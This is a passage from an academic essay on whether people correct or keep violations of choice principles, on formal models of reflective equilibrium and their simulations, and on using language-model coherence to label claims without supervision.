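People left more than a third of their conflicts with standard rules unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of this. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise a rule and 40% at their last, although this rise could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review. There, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck also mention a more principled reason, that someone can accept a rule in general and still make an exception to it.

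### Which violations people correct

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reproduced these results from the original data but objected to pooling the six rules. The experiment tested dominance with four questions and branch independence with only one, so dominance had far more influence on the total. Nielsen and Rehbeck also treated all the conflicts as independent, even when several came from the same person.

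Bayle and colleagues instead calculated a score for each person and each rule the person had accepted and broken:

(share of choices breaking the rule before revision − share after) / share before.

Someone who broke transitivity twice and corrected one violation scores one half. The researchers then compared the scores for each standard rule with those for its reverse. If people change their choices just as readily to fit a reversed rule, their changes are poor evidence that they accept the standard one. Only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives passed this test, and Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see violations of only these two rules as mistakes.

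The other four rules may have failed for different reasons. Participants corrected 79% of their conflicts with the consistency rule and never dropped it, but only seven conflicts arose with its reverse, too few for a useful comparison. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of gambles, which are hard to follow. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not have recognised that they were breaking these rules. If so, keeping their choices does not show that they rejected the rules.

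Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence in an online experiment with 500 participants. Three quarters accepted independence and one quarter accepted its reverse. When participants made choices that broke the rule they had accepted, they changed those choices to fit it 31% of the time. The rate was the same for both rules, so for this group, changing a choice to fit independence is hardly evidence of accepting it.

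All the evidence on transitivity comes from the 41 conflicts in the original experiment. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States, but it tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, because too few people accept reversed transitivity to allow a comparison. 78% accepted the standard rule and 51% accepted its reverse. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the standard rule and 7% of those of the reversed one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but most violations of the standard rule remained, even though it was one of the two rules that had passed the test.

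### Reconsidering retirement choices

Benjamin and colleagues had people repair cycles directly. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement and choose between safer and riskier plans. The same plans appeared in several formats, so students could contradict themselves across formats or produce a cycle within one. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure, most with different amounts of money. The figures below are for these 237.

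When two answers conflicted, participants saw both and said whether it made sense to choose the same way each time. If they said it did, they could change either answer to match the other. When answers formed a cycle, the researchers asked participants to rank the plans involved, or to tick a box if they did not want to rank them.

The researchers also included placebo revisions, in which participants reconsidered pairs of answers that already agreed. If people changed their answers just because they were asked to reconsider, they would have changed these too. Participants changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting ones.

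People shown their own preference cycles removed 73% of them by ranking the plans. For the remaining 160 cycles, the most common reason for not ranking the plans was not knowing which they preferred (46%). In another 15%, they said the plans were equally good, so in most of these cycles they did not defend their answers. A program that ranked the plans for the people who didn't know would have had to choose an order for them.

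The repairs did not stop people from producing new cycles. The average number of formats in which a participant had a cycle, out of three, fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session. It was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second session, then fell to 0.2. Ranking a few plans apparently corrected those answers but did little to change how people compared plans in general.

Violations of one principle, that having turned down a safe investment should not affect a later choice, did not decline. They occurred in 13.9% of possible cases at the start of the first session and 14.2% at the end of the second. Some participants may think that what they gave up matters, as Maurice did when he thought it cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains. But having turned down the safe investment made some people more cautious and about as many less cautious, and no single explanation fits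 both.

### Regret as a reason for a cycle

Turning down an option can also matter because people expect to regret it. Herweg and colleagues use three gambles, adapted from a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, to show how regret can produce a preference cycle. A computer draws one number from 1 to 100, which determines what all three gambles pay.

| Gamble | 1 to 30 | 31 to 70 | 71 to 100 |
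|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone might choose Y over X for fear of getting €5 when they could have had €14, Z over Y for fear of getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z for fear of getting €9 instead of €24. In the 1991 experiment, which paid half these amounts in pounds, 21 of the 100 participants made this cycle of choices.

Each of these choices also carries some regret of its own, since someone who picks Y over X may get €14 and miss €24. Whether a cycle results depends on how regret grows with the size of the loss. Suppose a person values an amount of money at its square root, and feels regret equal to the square of the difference in value. The expected regret from choosing gamble *x* over gamble *y* is then

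R(*x*, *y*) = Σ *p*<sub>*s*</sub> · max(0, √*y*<sub>*s*</sub> − √*x*<sub>*s*</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>*s*</sub> is the probability of each range of numbers, and *x*<sub>*s*</sub> and *y*<sub>*s*</sub> are what the gambles pay in that range. The person chooses whichever gamble has less expected regret.

| Pair | Expected regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 0.91 for X, 0.48 for Y | Y |
| Y or Z | 0.48 for Y, 0.39 for Z | Z |
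| Z or X | 1.08 for Z, 0.41 for X | X |

This person prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z without miscalculating or changing their mind. If they think regret is worth avoiding, they have a reason for each choice, because reversing it would expose them to more regret. They may also have accepted transitivity in the abstract, without thinking of a case like this. They then have to decide whether avoiding regret matters more to them than having a single ranking of the three gambles.

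### Violations that people keep on purpose

Herweg and colleagues wanted to know how often people break such principles intentionally. They tested 237 people, mostly students, in Bonn with four principles: transitivity, dominance, consistency and branch independence. They redesigned Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in several ways:

- They left out the control rules, which they thought made the standard ones look more attractive.
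- They used gambles that could give people a reason to break a principle to avoid regret, and showed what both gambles in a pair would pay for each number drawn.
- They called the principles "choice assistants", partly because they thought German students might treat a "rule" like a regulation.
- They reminded participants what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, without describing the choices as inconsistent.
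- They let every participant revise every choice related to a principle, including those that already followed it, and showed these choices together.

Fewer people accepted the principles than in Ohio. Of the participants, 68% accepted transitivity and 28% broke it at least once. As before, accepting a principle did not make people less likely to break it.

The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the principle and changing their choices to fit it. They counted it as intentional if the person ended up not accepting the principle and still breaking it. There were 948 combinations of a participant and one of the four principles. In 59% of them, the person never broke the principle, and in another 16% the pattern was unclear. Of the remaining quarter, 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. For transitivity alone, 73% were intentional.

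Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures for transitivity suggest the opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 66% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 5%. Counting only these two responses, about 7% of the violations were intentional by a similar definition.

Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had accepted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues also left out people who had rejected it from the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%.

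But including them may overstate how many people reject transitivity. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a principle may decline it because they expect to follow it anyway. If that person then violates the principle and does not bother to revise anything, Herweg and colleagues count the violation as intentional. In 29% of the intentional cases across all four principles, the person had changed their mind about the principle after seeing their choices, which suggests reflection. In the rest, the person had declined the principle from the beginning, and it is harder to tell whether they were standing by their choices or just moving on.

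Differences between the gambles could explain some of the remaining gap between 43% and 7%. Bayle and colleagues note that two of the three sets of gambles Nielsen and Rehbeck used for transitivity had one option that was clearly the best. Anyone who produced a cycle there had probably not been paying attention, and would see the mistake on a second look. Herweg and colleagues' gambles involved closer trade-offs, so a person's reasons for a cycle could still seem good on a second look.

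Regret fits this explanation, but a check by Herweg and colleagues suggests it isn't a major cause of transitivity violations. They showed the same gambles to another 112 people without indicating which payments went with the same number. This should have made regret less salient, yet more people broke transitivity (45%), and 83% of the clear cases were intentional. More than half of the original participants had broken dominance, but nobody did in the new format, perhaps because it made the better gamble obvious.

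The wording and the revision procedure may also matter. Telling people that their choices are inconsistent with a rule suggests that the choices are wrong, whereas telling them what an assistant would have picked does not. Nielsen and Rehbeck also presented violations one at a time, which makes each look like an isolated mistake. Someone who sees that they have broken a principle twice may start to doubt it. These explanations are plausible, but no one has tested them separately, since Herweg and colleagues changed the wording and the revision procedure together.

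### Revising to please the experimenter

A person who changes an answer after a prompt may be correcting it by their own standards, or may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. All these experiments tried to reduce this pressure by letting people keep their conflicting answers, but the prompts were not entirely neutral. For instance, Benjamin and colleagues introduced the ranking task by saying that they could not work out how to rank the person's options, which invites the person to help.

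Control rules are a good way to detect people who would follow any rule. Such people would have changed their choices to fit reversed transitivity, and no one in Ohio did. But control rules do not detect participants who guess which rules the experimenter considers sensible. The reversed rules were deliberately unattractive, which would have made guessing easy.

The placebo comparison has a similar limit. Participants revised almost none of the placebo pairs, which shows that people do not change their answers just because someone asks about them. But Benjamin and colleagues introduced conflicting pairs with the word "but", and placebo pairs without it. Someone who wanted to please the researchers, and assumed they disliked contradictions, would have revised only the conflicting pairs. Some of the 46% of conflicting pairs that participants revised could therefore reflect compliance.

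Other evidence on compliance is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions about conflicting pairs. Only 1% of the explanations for changing an answer, and 3% of those for keeping both, were that the person had done what the experimenters wanted, but people may not admit to this or even notice it. Comparing the two sessions is a more useful test, since people who were working out what they prefer should reach similar answers each time. Participants' initial answers agreed across sessions 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2% of the time, a small improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance.

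Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment gives more reason for suspicion. It included a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong. When participants with below-average scores broke independence, they changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If people changed their choices because they understood independence and agreed with it, one would expect the higher scorers to side with it more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation. Some people may use a rule to settle choices they find hard, and one participant said that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

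A sincere revision may still not follow from what the person thought before. When people in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment explained why they had changed an answer, 46% of their explanations were that the first choice had been a mistake, and 38% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take both as support for the principle, because they think the questions helped people understand their own preferences better.

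That may be true of many participants, but people can also form new preferences while answering questions, whether a researcher or a language model is asking. Suppose Lena sees her cycle and gives up her preference for B over C. If she says she had forgotten how often her father will need driving to hospital, her revision tracks her standpoint, because she already cared about helping him. If she says only that C now seems better, she may have noticed something she already cared about or formed a new preference. To find out which, the interviewer would have to ask her what had changed.

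## Reflective equilibrium as a computed procedure

Philosophers have a method for resolving conflicts between rules and judgments, like those that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants faced. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman argued that people should change a rule when it supports an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) notes that philosophers now routinely appeal to the method, but that many debates about it have been inconclusive because they relied on vague descriptions of it.

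When a principle and a judgment conflict, Goodman's version leaves the hardest part to the person, who must decide which one to keep. A computer needs an explicit rule for this. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) supply one in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* by scoring every combination of principles and judgments.

### How the score works

The model starts with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences about some topic together with their negations. A fixed set of arguments specifies which sentences follow from which. The person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain less obvious contradictions. She need not have a view on every sentence in the pool.

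A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, and its members are its principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves. The achievement function *Z* then scores a set of commitments *C* and a theory *T*, given the commitments *C*<sub>0</sub> that the person started with:

*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> · account(*C*, *T*) + α<sub>S</sub> · systematicity(*T*) + α<sub>F</sub> · faithfulness(*C*, *C*<sub>0</sub>).

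The three weights are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Account measures how well the theory's content matches the person's current commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail adds a penalty of 1. Each sentence that the theory entails, but on which the person has no view, adds 0.3. If *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, then

account = 1 − (sum of penalties / *N*)².

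Faithfulness uses the same formula to compare her current commitments with her initial ones. Each initial commitment that she now denies or no longer holds adds a penalty of 1, while new commitments add no penalty. Because the formula squares the total penalty, the first point lowers faithfulness only a little, and each further point lowers it more than the one before.

Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles:

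systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)².

A theory with no principles scores 0.

### Lena's four verdicts

Suppose Lena is thinking about work and family, and the pool contains these five sentences and their negations:

- P: Family always has to come before work.
- V1: Her brother had to leave a conference when their father fell ill.
- V2: Her cousin had to turn down a posting abroad while his wife was in hospital.
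- V3: A colleague had to go part-time when his son was ill.
- V4: Her friend Maya was free to take a research post abroad, although Maya's parents, who are in good health, wanted her to stay.

Lena accepts the four verdicts and has no view on P. Given the facts, P entails V1, V2 and V3 and contradicts V4. For any choice of weights, at least one of the following end states has the highest possible score.

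| End state | Theory | Lena's commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle survives | P | P, V1, V2, V3, not V4 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 − 0.04α<sub>F</sub> |
| Verdict survives | V1, V2, V3, V4 | V1, V2, V3, V4, not P | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 − 0.36α<sub>S</sub> |
| Both survive | P | P, V1, V2, V3, V4 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.04α<sub>A</sub> |

If Lena keeps the principle, she denies one of her initial commitments, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. If she keeps the verdict instead, her theory must list all four verdicts as separate principles, because none follows from the others. The theory's content has five sentences, since V4 also entails that P is false, so its systematicity is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64.

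Lena therefore keeps the verdict about Maya and rejects the principle P only if α<sub>S</sub> is less than a ninth of α<sub>A</sub> and less than a ninth of α<sub>F</sub>. Since the weights add up to 1, systematicity must have less than 1/19 of the total, or about 5%. If either condition fails, she accepts P. She then gives up the verdict if account has more weight than faithfulness, and keeps it if faithfulness has more. If a programmer drew the weights at random, with every combination equally likely, Lena would keep the verdict and reject P about 5% of the time, and each of the other two outcomes would occur about 47% of the time.

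When both survive, Lena's commitments contradict each other, but this state can still have the highest possible score, which would make it a global optimum. Beisbart and colleagues therefore count a global optimum as a reflective equilibrium only if its theory and commitments are also consistent with each other. It is a full equilibrium if the commitments and the theory's content are the same.

Lena's four verdicts were consistent from the start, so a procedure that only removed conflicts would have left them unchanged. But with most weights, this procedure makes her accept a principle she had no view on, and in nearly half of all cases it also makes her change her mind about Maya.

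*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example with the same structure. It starts with three consistent commitments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one entails the commitments about the judge and about pushing the man, but contradicts the one about the bystander. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the model's result includes the principle and the conclusion that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

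The model also gives every commitment equal weight, so how sure Lena is about Maya makes no difference. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that people are more committed to some things than to others. They say the model could easily include this, much as an entrenchment order does, but they left it out to limit the number of adjustable settings. If the verdict about Maya counted three times as much as each of the others, giving it up would lower the score by 0.36α<sub>F</sub> instead of 0.04α<sub>F</sub>. Rejecting the principle would then score better than giving up the verdict whenever faithfulness had more weight than systematicity.

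### Revising the theory and the commitments in turn

A separate procedure searches for the theory and commitments with the highest score, *Z*. The program first holds the commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest *Z*. Then it holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest *Z*. It repeats these steps until neither changes anything. When several options tie for the best score, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

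Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. With these weights, P scores 0.976 and the list of four verdicts scores 0.801, so the program adopts P. Next it revises Lena's commitments. Accepting P and denying V4 scores 0.996, while accepting P and keeping V4 scores 0.986, so she gives up her verdict about Maya. Another round changes nothing, so the program stops.

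The program stops at a fixed point. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always reaches one, because *Z* never falls and there are only finitely many states. But a fixed point may not be a global optimum, since each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. The last row of the next table is an example.

| α<sub>A</sub>, α<sub>S</sub>, α<sub>F</sub> | *Z* if the principle survives | *Z* if the verdict survives | *Z* if both survive | Where the program stops |
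|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.996 | 0.802 | 0.986 | Principle survives |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.892 | 0.992 | Both survive |
| 0.48, 0.04, 0.48 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.981 | Verdict survives |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.968 | Verdict survives |

With the weights in the last row, the list of verdicts scores 0.961 in the first step and P scores 0.946. The program adopts the list, and Lena then rejects P. The state with P would score 0.996, but she would have to change her theory and her commitments together to reach it, because replacing only the theory would lower the score to 0.872. Whether she keeps her verdict about Maya therefore depends on the search method as well as the weights.

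Beisbart and colleagues point out that this raises a question about justification. Lena is justified in stopping where the program stops if a good process is what justifies a view, but not if the quality of the final state matters, because a better one exists. Most of their paper takes the second approach, which also fits better with Street's view that people's reasons do not depend on anyone working them out. But this approach assumes that *Z* correctly measures what follows from a standpoint, and the example gives reason to doubt that.

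### What happens in simulations

Beisbart and colleagues tested their model on a pool of seven sentences. With their usual weights and 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points were global optima, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they used random weights and four fixed sets of initial commitments, the figures fell to 88% and 65%.

Freivogel ran a larger study to test the objection that reflective equilibrium lets people end up almost anywhere. He generated 13,000 sets of random arguments among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He searched for weights that would often produce full equilibria, and chose the ones he used in the trolley example. Even so, only 13,621 of the 26,000 starting points (about 52%) led to a full equilibrium.

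Of these starting points, 77% led to exactly one full equilibrium and the rest to two or more. A starting point can lead to several because the program sometimes has to choose between options with the same score. When both starting points for the same set of arguments led to exactly one full equilibrium, it was the same equilibrium 27% of the time.

Freivogel also measured whether people who started apart moved closer together. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. This was true of 7% of the pairs of starting points and 31% of the pairs of end points. Part of this increase came from removing contradictions within each set rather than from greater agreement, because a set that contradicts itself cannot be compatible with any other. Average similarity, which also counts partial agreement, rose less, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

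To test whether "anything goes", he took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In the median set, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only 22 of these equilibria were different. So the model rules out most combinations of views, but it does not rule out individual views in the same way. In all 30 sets, every sentence and its negation each appeared in at least one equilibrium, so any claim or its opposite could be justified from some starting point.

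A Humean constructivist can accept that different starting points lead to different outcomes when the starting points reflect different values. Several outcomes from a single starting point are harder to accept. Freivogel found that these outcomes together contained every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs, but a choice between two equilibria could still matter a great deal to the person making it.

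In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of weights, with pools of 12 to 18 sentences. They draw no general conclusion about how well any variant works, because the results depended so much on the weights and the size of the pool. In their *Summary*, they describe the overall share of full equilibria as "rather low", although some combinations of weights produced an acceptable one. They also identify a flaw in the measure of systematicity: it gives every theory with a single principle the top score, however little follows from that principle. By this measure, a theory that consists only of Lena's verdict about Maya is as systematic as one that consists only of the principle that family always comes first.

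Some variants use plain proportions instead of squares in the score. For these, Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account outweighs faithfulness, the theory's content matches the commitments exactly at every global optimum. If faithfulness outweighs account, the person keeps all her initial commitments. Lena's example has the same dividing line with either formula. But her verdict overrides the principle when the weight of systematicity is less than a third of each of the other weights with plain proportions, or less than a ninth with squares, and nothing in her standpoint favours squares over proportions.

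Other variants change one sentence at a time, because the number of possible sets of commitments soon becomes too large to check. Lena's five sentences allow only 243 sets, while the 25 sentences in a reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem allow about 850 billion. One-step variants can handle larger pools of sentences, but their fixed points are less often global optima.

Critics also say that reflective equilibrium merely tidies up the prejudices people start with. *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, a conference poster by Freivogel, compares the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles behind the initial commitments and adjusts the commitments to fit. The other keeps consistent commitments as they are and drops one at random if they conflict. The model did better than these procedures with some weights,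 and Freivogel reports that the weights which work well generally favour account and systematicity. The 11,250 setups he describes used only two combinations of weights, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

The comparison also counts moving further from the starting point as a success. This makes sense if the initial commitments are prejudices. But if they are the only standard for the person's reasons, as Humean constructivists believe, moving away from them has to be justified by her other values.

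### Agents who handle conflicts differently

In these simulations, one person's results vary only because of ties. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model that allows for another source of variation. Its simulated agents consider cases one at a time, and each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. An agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features in which another case may differ from it and still fall under the principle. Some cases also come with an intuition to accept or reject them.

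When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, move the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision. Suppose the central case is YYYN, the tolerance is one feature in four, and the agent has an intuition that NYYY falls under the principle. The two cases differ in two features, so the principle excludes NYYY. Moving the central case to NYYN or YYYY would include it. The two resulting principles treat later cases differently, and the agent never reopens a case it has decided, so a small early choice can have lasting effects.

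Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents, and groups whose agents had little in common reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same principle helped, but the agents still diverged, and did so more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each intuition could conflict with the principle and force another choice. Agents converged much more when they also handled conflicts in the same way, considered cases in the same order, had equally many intuitions and agreed on which features mattered most. Even then, agents who chose at random among the four responses to a conflict converged least.

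These agents have no values beyond their principles and intuitions, so they have no reason to prefer one response to another. A real person might have such a reason. Lena, for example, may think that a feature such as illness matters more than distance, and she would then know which way to move the central case. The simulations therefore show how much the method leaves open, but a person's standpoint may settle some of it.

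In later simulations that Brun and colleagues describe, agents tell one another how they have classified each case and treat these decisions as precedents. Groups that communicate more are more likely to agree on a principle. Hearing her friends' decisions helps Lena work out what her own values support if she cares about following precedent or thinks her friends are good judges of such cases. Otherwise, it only moves her views closer to theirs.

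### Are several outcomes arbitrary?

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, argue that an outcome isn't arbitrary just because others were possible. People may reach different equilibria because they have different goals, background theories or initial commitments. Most accounts of justification allow for this, since people with different evidence can be justified in believing different things. People who share all of these may still differ because they dealt with conflicts in a different order, or because two positions were equally good. Changing the theory of justification would not remove such a tie, which Beisbart and Brun compare to the one between rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, each of which does better by some standards and worse by others.

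This is a good reply to the charge that anything goes, and Freivogel's 22 equilibria from 870 starting points support it. But it relies partly on the fact that justified beliefs can be false, so two people can be justified in believing incompatible things. Constructivists can't use this as freely, because if reaching an equilibrium is what makes a claim about Lena's reasons true, two incompatible equilibria make incompatible claims true. They could instead treat the method as a fallible way of finding out what follows from her standpoint. A tie would then suggest either that her standpoint leaves the matter open or that the method has missed something.

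An example from Beisbart and colleagues shows how much tied optima can differ. Someone starts with five commitments, *s*<sub>3</sub> to *s*<sub>7</sub>. One principle entails *s*<sub>3</sub>, *s*<sub>4</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> but contradicts *s*<sub>6</sub>. A rival principle entails *s*<sub>5</sub>, *s*<sub>6</sub> and *s*<sub>7</sub> but contradicts *s*<sub>4</sub>. With the weights Beisbart and colleagues usually use, there are two global optima, one for each principle, and only *s*<sub>5</sub> belongs to both. A random choice in the program determines which one the person reaches.

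Each outcome is defensible, and the person may adopt either. But if the program reports only the one it happened to reach, it imposes on the person everything in that outcome except *s*<sub>5</sub>. The program could avoid this by following both branches and reporting what they share. Beisbart and colleagues mention branching but leave open whether it is advisable.

### Is simplicity Lena's value or the model's?

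Ties are only part of the problem, because most outcomes also depend on the weights. Beisbart and colleagues list several ways to set them. The weights might be part of the method, in which case philosophers could look for the ones that give the most plausible results. They might depend on the topic and context. Or each person might choose her own, although the method would then give less specific advice and could seem arbitrary.

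The weight given to systematicity matters most here, because without it Lena would have no reason to revise her verdict about Maya. It also affects how much people agree. When Freivogel gave systematicity a weight of 0.55, 57% of the pairs of end points were compatible, and the median number of equilibria was 16. With systematicity at 0.10 and faithfulness at 0.44, 23% of the pairs were compatible and the median was 55. A shared preference for simple theories can make people who use the model agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that they had similar values.

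Lena may hold this preference herself, perhaps because she distrusts exceptions she cannot explain or wants a rule her younger colleagues can remember. A constructivist can then say that systematicity belongs in the calculation because she values it, and that a revision based on it reflects her standpoint.

Lena is unlikely to know whether it deserves a weight of 0.04 or 0.06, but she may not need to. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several combinations of weights give the same global optima, so does every combination between them. Suppose Lena says that systematicity and faithfulness should each get at least 0.1, and that account should get at least twice as much as faithfulness. The combinations she would accept form a triangle. Its corners, in the order account, systematicity and faithfulness, are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). At all three corners, the only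 global optimum is the state in which P survives, so it is also the only global optimum for every other combination in the triangle.

That would settle what the model recommends, but Lena might still object when she sees the result. If she finds it absurd that Maya had to stay at home, this counts against the weights as well as the verdict. Her objection cannot change the weights in the model, because they are not in the sentence pool and stay fixed during a run. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether people may revise their epistemic goals while they look for an equilibrium. A constructivist should probably allow this, because a preference for simplicity is one attitude among others and can be revised in light of them.

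Alternatively, Lena may not care about simplicity, and the model adds it. Beisbart and Brun include it anyway because, if systematicity did not count, people could reach an equilibrium just by declaring their existing commitments to be their theory, and they would learn nothing. Beisbart and Brun also think that reflective equilibrium provides the kind of justification needed to understand a subject through a theory, and that simplicity is one of several virtues such a theory should have.

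This is a good reason for someone who wants a theory of family obligations. Lena only wants to know what she has reason to do, and a set of values isn't more likely to be hers just because it is simpler. Without systematicity, the model would keep all four of her verdicts and reject P. If her verdicts don't conflict, a constructivist can say that they needed no repair.

Constructivists could also try to show that anyone who makes judgments about reasons is already committed to simplicity, as Street does for the rule about means and ends. The most promising argument is that if illness in the family is a reason to put work second in one case, it must also be a reason in any case that is the same in every relevant respect. But this only requires Lena to treat like cases alike, which she can do with four principles as well as with one. Someone who judges each case by its own details is still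 making judgments about reasons, so a preference for fewer principles needs some other basis in Lena's standpoint.

In practice, Lena might look for a better principle before giving up her verdict. Maya's parents were well, while the other three cases all involved illness. The principle that family has to come before work when, and only when, a relative is ill entails all four of her verdicts. If the pool contained this principle, accepting it would give a score of 1 for any weights. But the original pool did not contain it, and the model cannot add sentences.

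However, the same method would give a perfect score to the principle that family always comes first, except in Maya's case. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles out of the pool, so someone has to judge in advance which exceptions are reasonable. If the programmer leaves out the principle about illness, the model can reject Lena's verdict about Maya, even though Lena could have explained in one sentence why Maya's case was different.

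## Language models as judges of whether values cohere

The formal models of reflective equilibrium need a fixed list of sentences and a record of which follow from which. A pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text, can work without either. Lena could describe Maya's situation in her own words, and the model could estimate how likely her verdict about Maya is, given her verdicts about her brother, her cousin and her colleague. Researchers have built procedures that use such estimates to decide which answers belong together. But the estimates reflect what people who say one thing usually also say, which can differ from what follows from their statements.

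### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to train language models on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. In their method, internal coherence maximization, a pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false without seeing any correct labels. The researchers then train the model on its own labels. The method looks for the set of labels *D* with the highest score:

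U(*D*) = α · Σ log P(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, all the other labelled claims) − I(*D*).

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a claim and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its label. The sum, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. I(*D*) counts contradictions under simple rules the researchers supply, for example, that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right.

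Their illustration has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Under the rules, exactly one claim in each pair is true, so there are four ways to label them. Two of these labelings each follow a single pattern. In one, honesty and correct code are the harmless options, and in the other, lying and cheating are. Both patterns are logically consistent, but the first scores higher because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

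Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims at random, usually eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to one it has already labelled.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts another one, it tries every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keeps the best.
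5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The last step helps the program escape a poor set of labels. With the researchers' settings, the program accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first iteration and about 2% of the time at the thousandth.

Contradictions have little effect on the score. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, so a contradiction between two claims lowers the score about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of one label. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the program removes them in a separate step.

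### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on labels from other sources. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
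| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

In the first three rows, the reference labels are correct answers to factual questions, and the model did almost as well without them. On the blog posts, it did much better than people, who were right about 60% of the time. This is strong evidence that a pretrained model can recover facts from how its answers fit together.

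The last row is the closest to a question about values. Each human training label was one person's opinion, while the test counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of four people. By this measure, the model's own labels were better than human ones. But a person with unusual tastes would score badly on this test even if they never contradicted themselves, so the result may show only that the model is closer to majority opinion than a single person is.

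A further experiment suggests that the model's mistakes are not random. The researchers randomly changed some of a set of correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's labels. Models given the altered set did worse than models given the model's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's labels, including the wrong ones, fit its own understanding of the task. If so, its mistakes about a person's values would also lean towards whatever the model takes to be the normal view.

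Wen and colleagues also tested the method without its rules against contradiction. The results became only moderately worse on misconceptions. The program nearly always ended up giving every claim the same label on helpful replies, because a label that never changes is easy to predict. The researchers regard mutual predictability as the main reason the method works, but this failure shows that a set of answers can be highly predictable and still make no sense.

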